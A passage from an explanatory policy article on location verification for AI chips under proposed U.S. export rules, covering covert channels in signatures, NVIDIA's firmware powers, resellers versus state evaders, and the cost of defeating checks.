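The other risk is that the signature could carry hidden information. Common signature schemes use a random number, and cryptographers have known since the 1980s that a signer can hide a message in it. With a 384-bit elliptic-curve signature, a vendor that knew the chip's private key could recover up to 48 bytes from each reply. One reply a day would carry about 17.5 kilobytes a year, which is far too little to copy a large AI model, but a single reply could leak an encryption key. There is no public evidence that NVIDIA does this, but a customer cannot rule it out by examining the signatures, and most of NVIDIA's firmware is closed.

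NVIDIA already has greater powers than these. It signs the firmware that its chips accept, so it could ship a hidden shutdown function in an ordinary update, with or without a location law. It can also revoke a chip's certificate. The chip would still run, but it would fail every check that relied on the certificate, and under a compulsory scheme its owner might lose access to new chips. China's regulator has reason to worry about dependence on an American vendor, but a signed location reply increases that dependence only slightly. Publishing the source code for the location function would answer some of the doubts if customers could confirm that their chips run that code.

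### A careless reseller or a state

The dispute over feasibility depends on what kind of operator the check must withstand, which the June text doesn't specify. It calls for "reliable verification" and "significant confidence", terms that could describe very different systems.

A daily signed reply would work well against a reseller who ships servers to China and hopes nobody checks. The reseller is unlikely to have a chip laboratory, and an H100 that stops replying, or replies too slowly for a chip supposedly in Singapore, would give an investigator a lead. The smuggling cases that supporters cite mostly involve businesses and intermediaries of this kind. A state could extract keys, take over landmark servers or build fast private connections, so the industry's objection that the method is "untested" is much stronger when the operator is a state.

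Commerce could settle the question by stating how much evading the check should cost. Suppose a smuggler earns an extra $10,000 on each GPU sold in China. If extracting the key costs $50,000 per chip, the check would deter the smuggler, but a government that wanted 1,000 GPUs for a military project might accept the additional $50 million.

The June text requires an estimate of what it would cost to defeat the mechanisms at scale, as part of a study due two years after the act becomes law. But Commerce must issue its final rule within one year, so it would have to choose the first mechanisms before the estimate was due.
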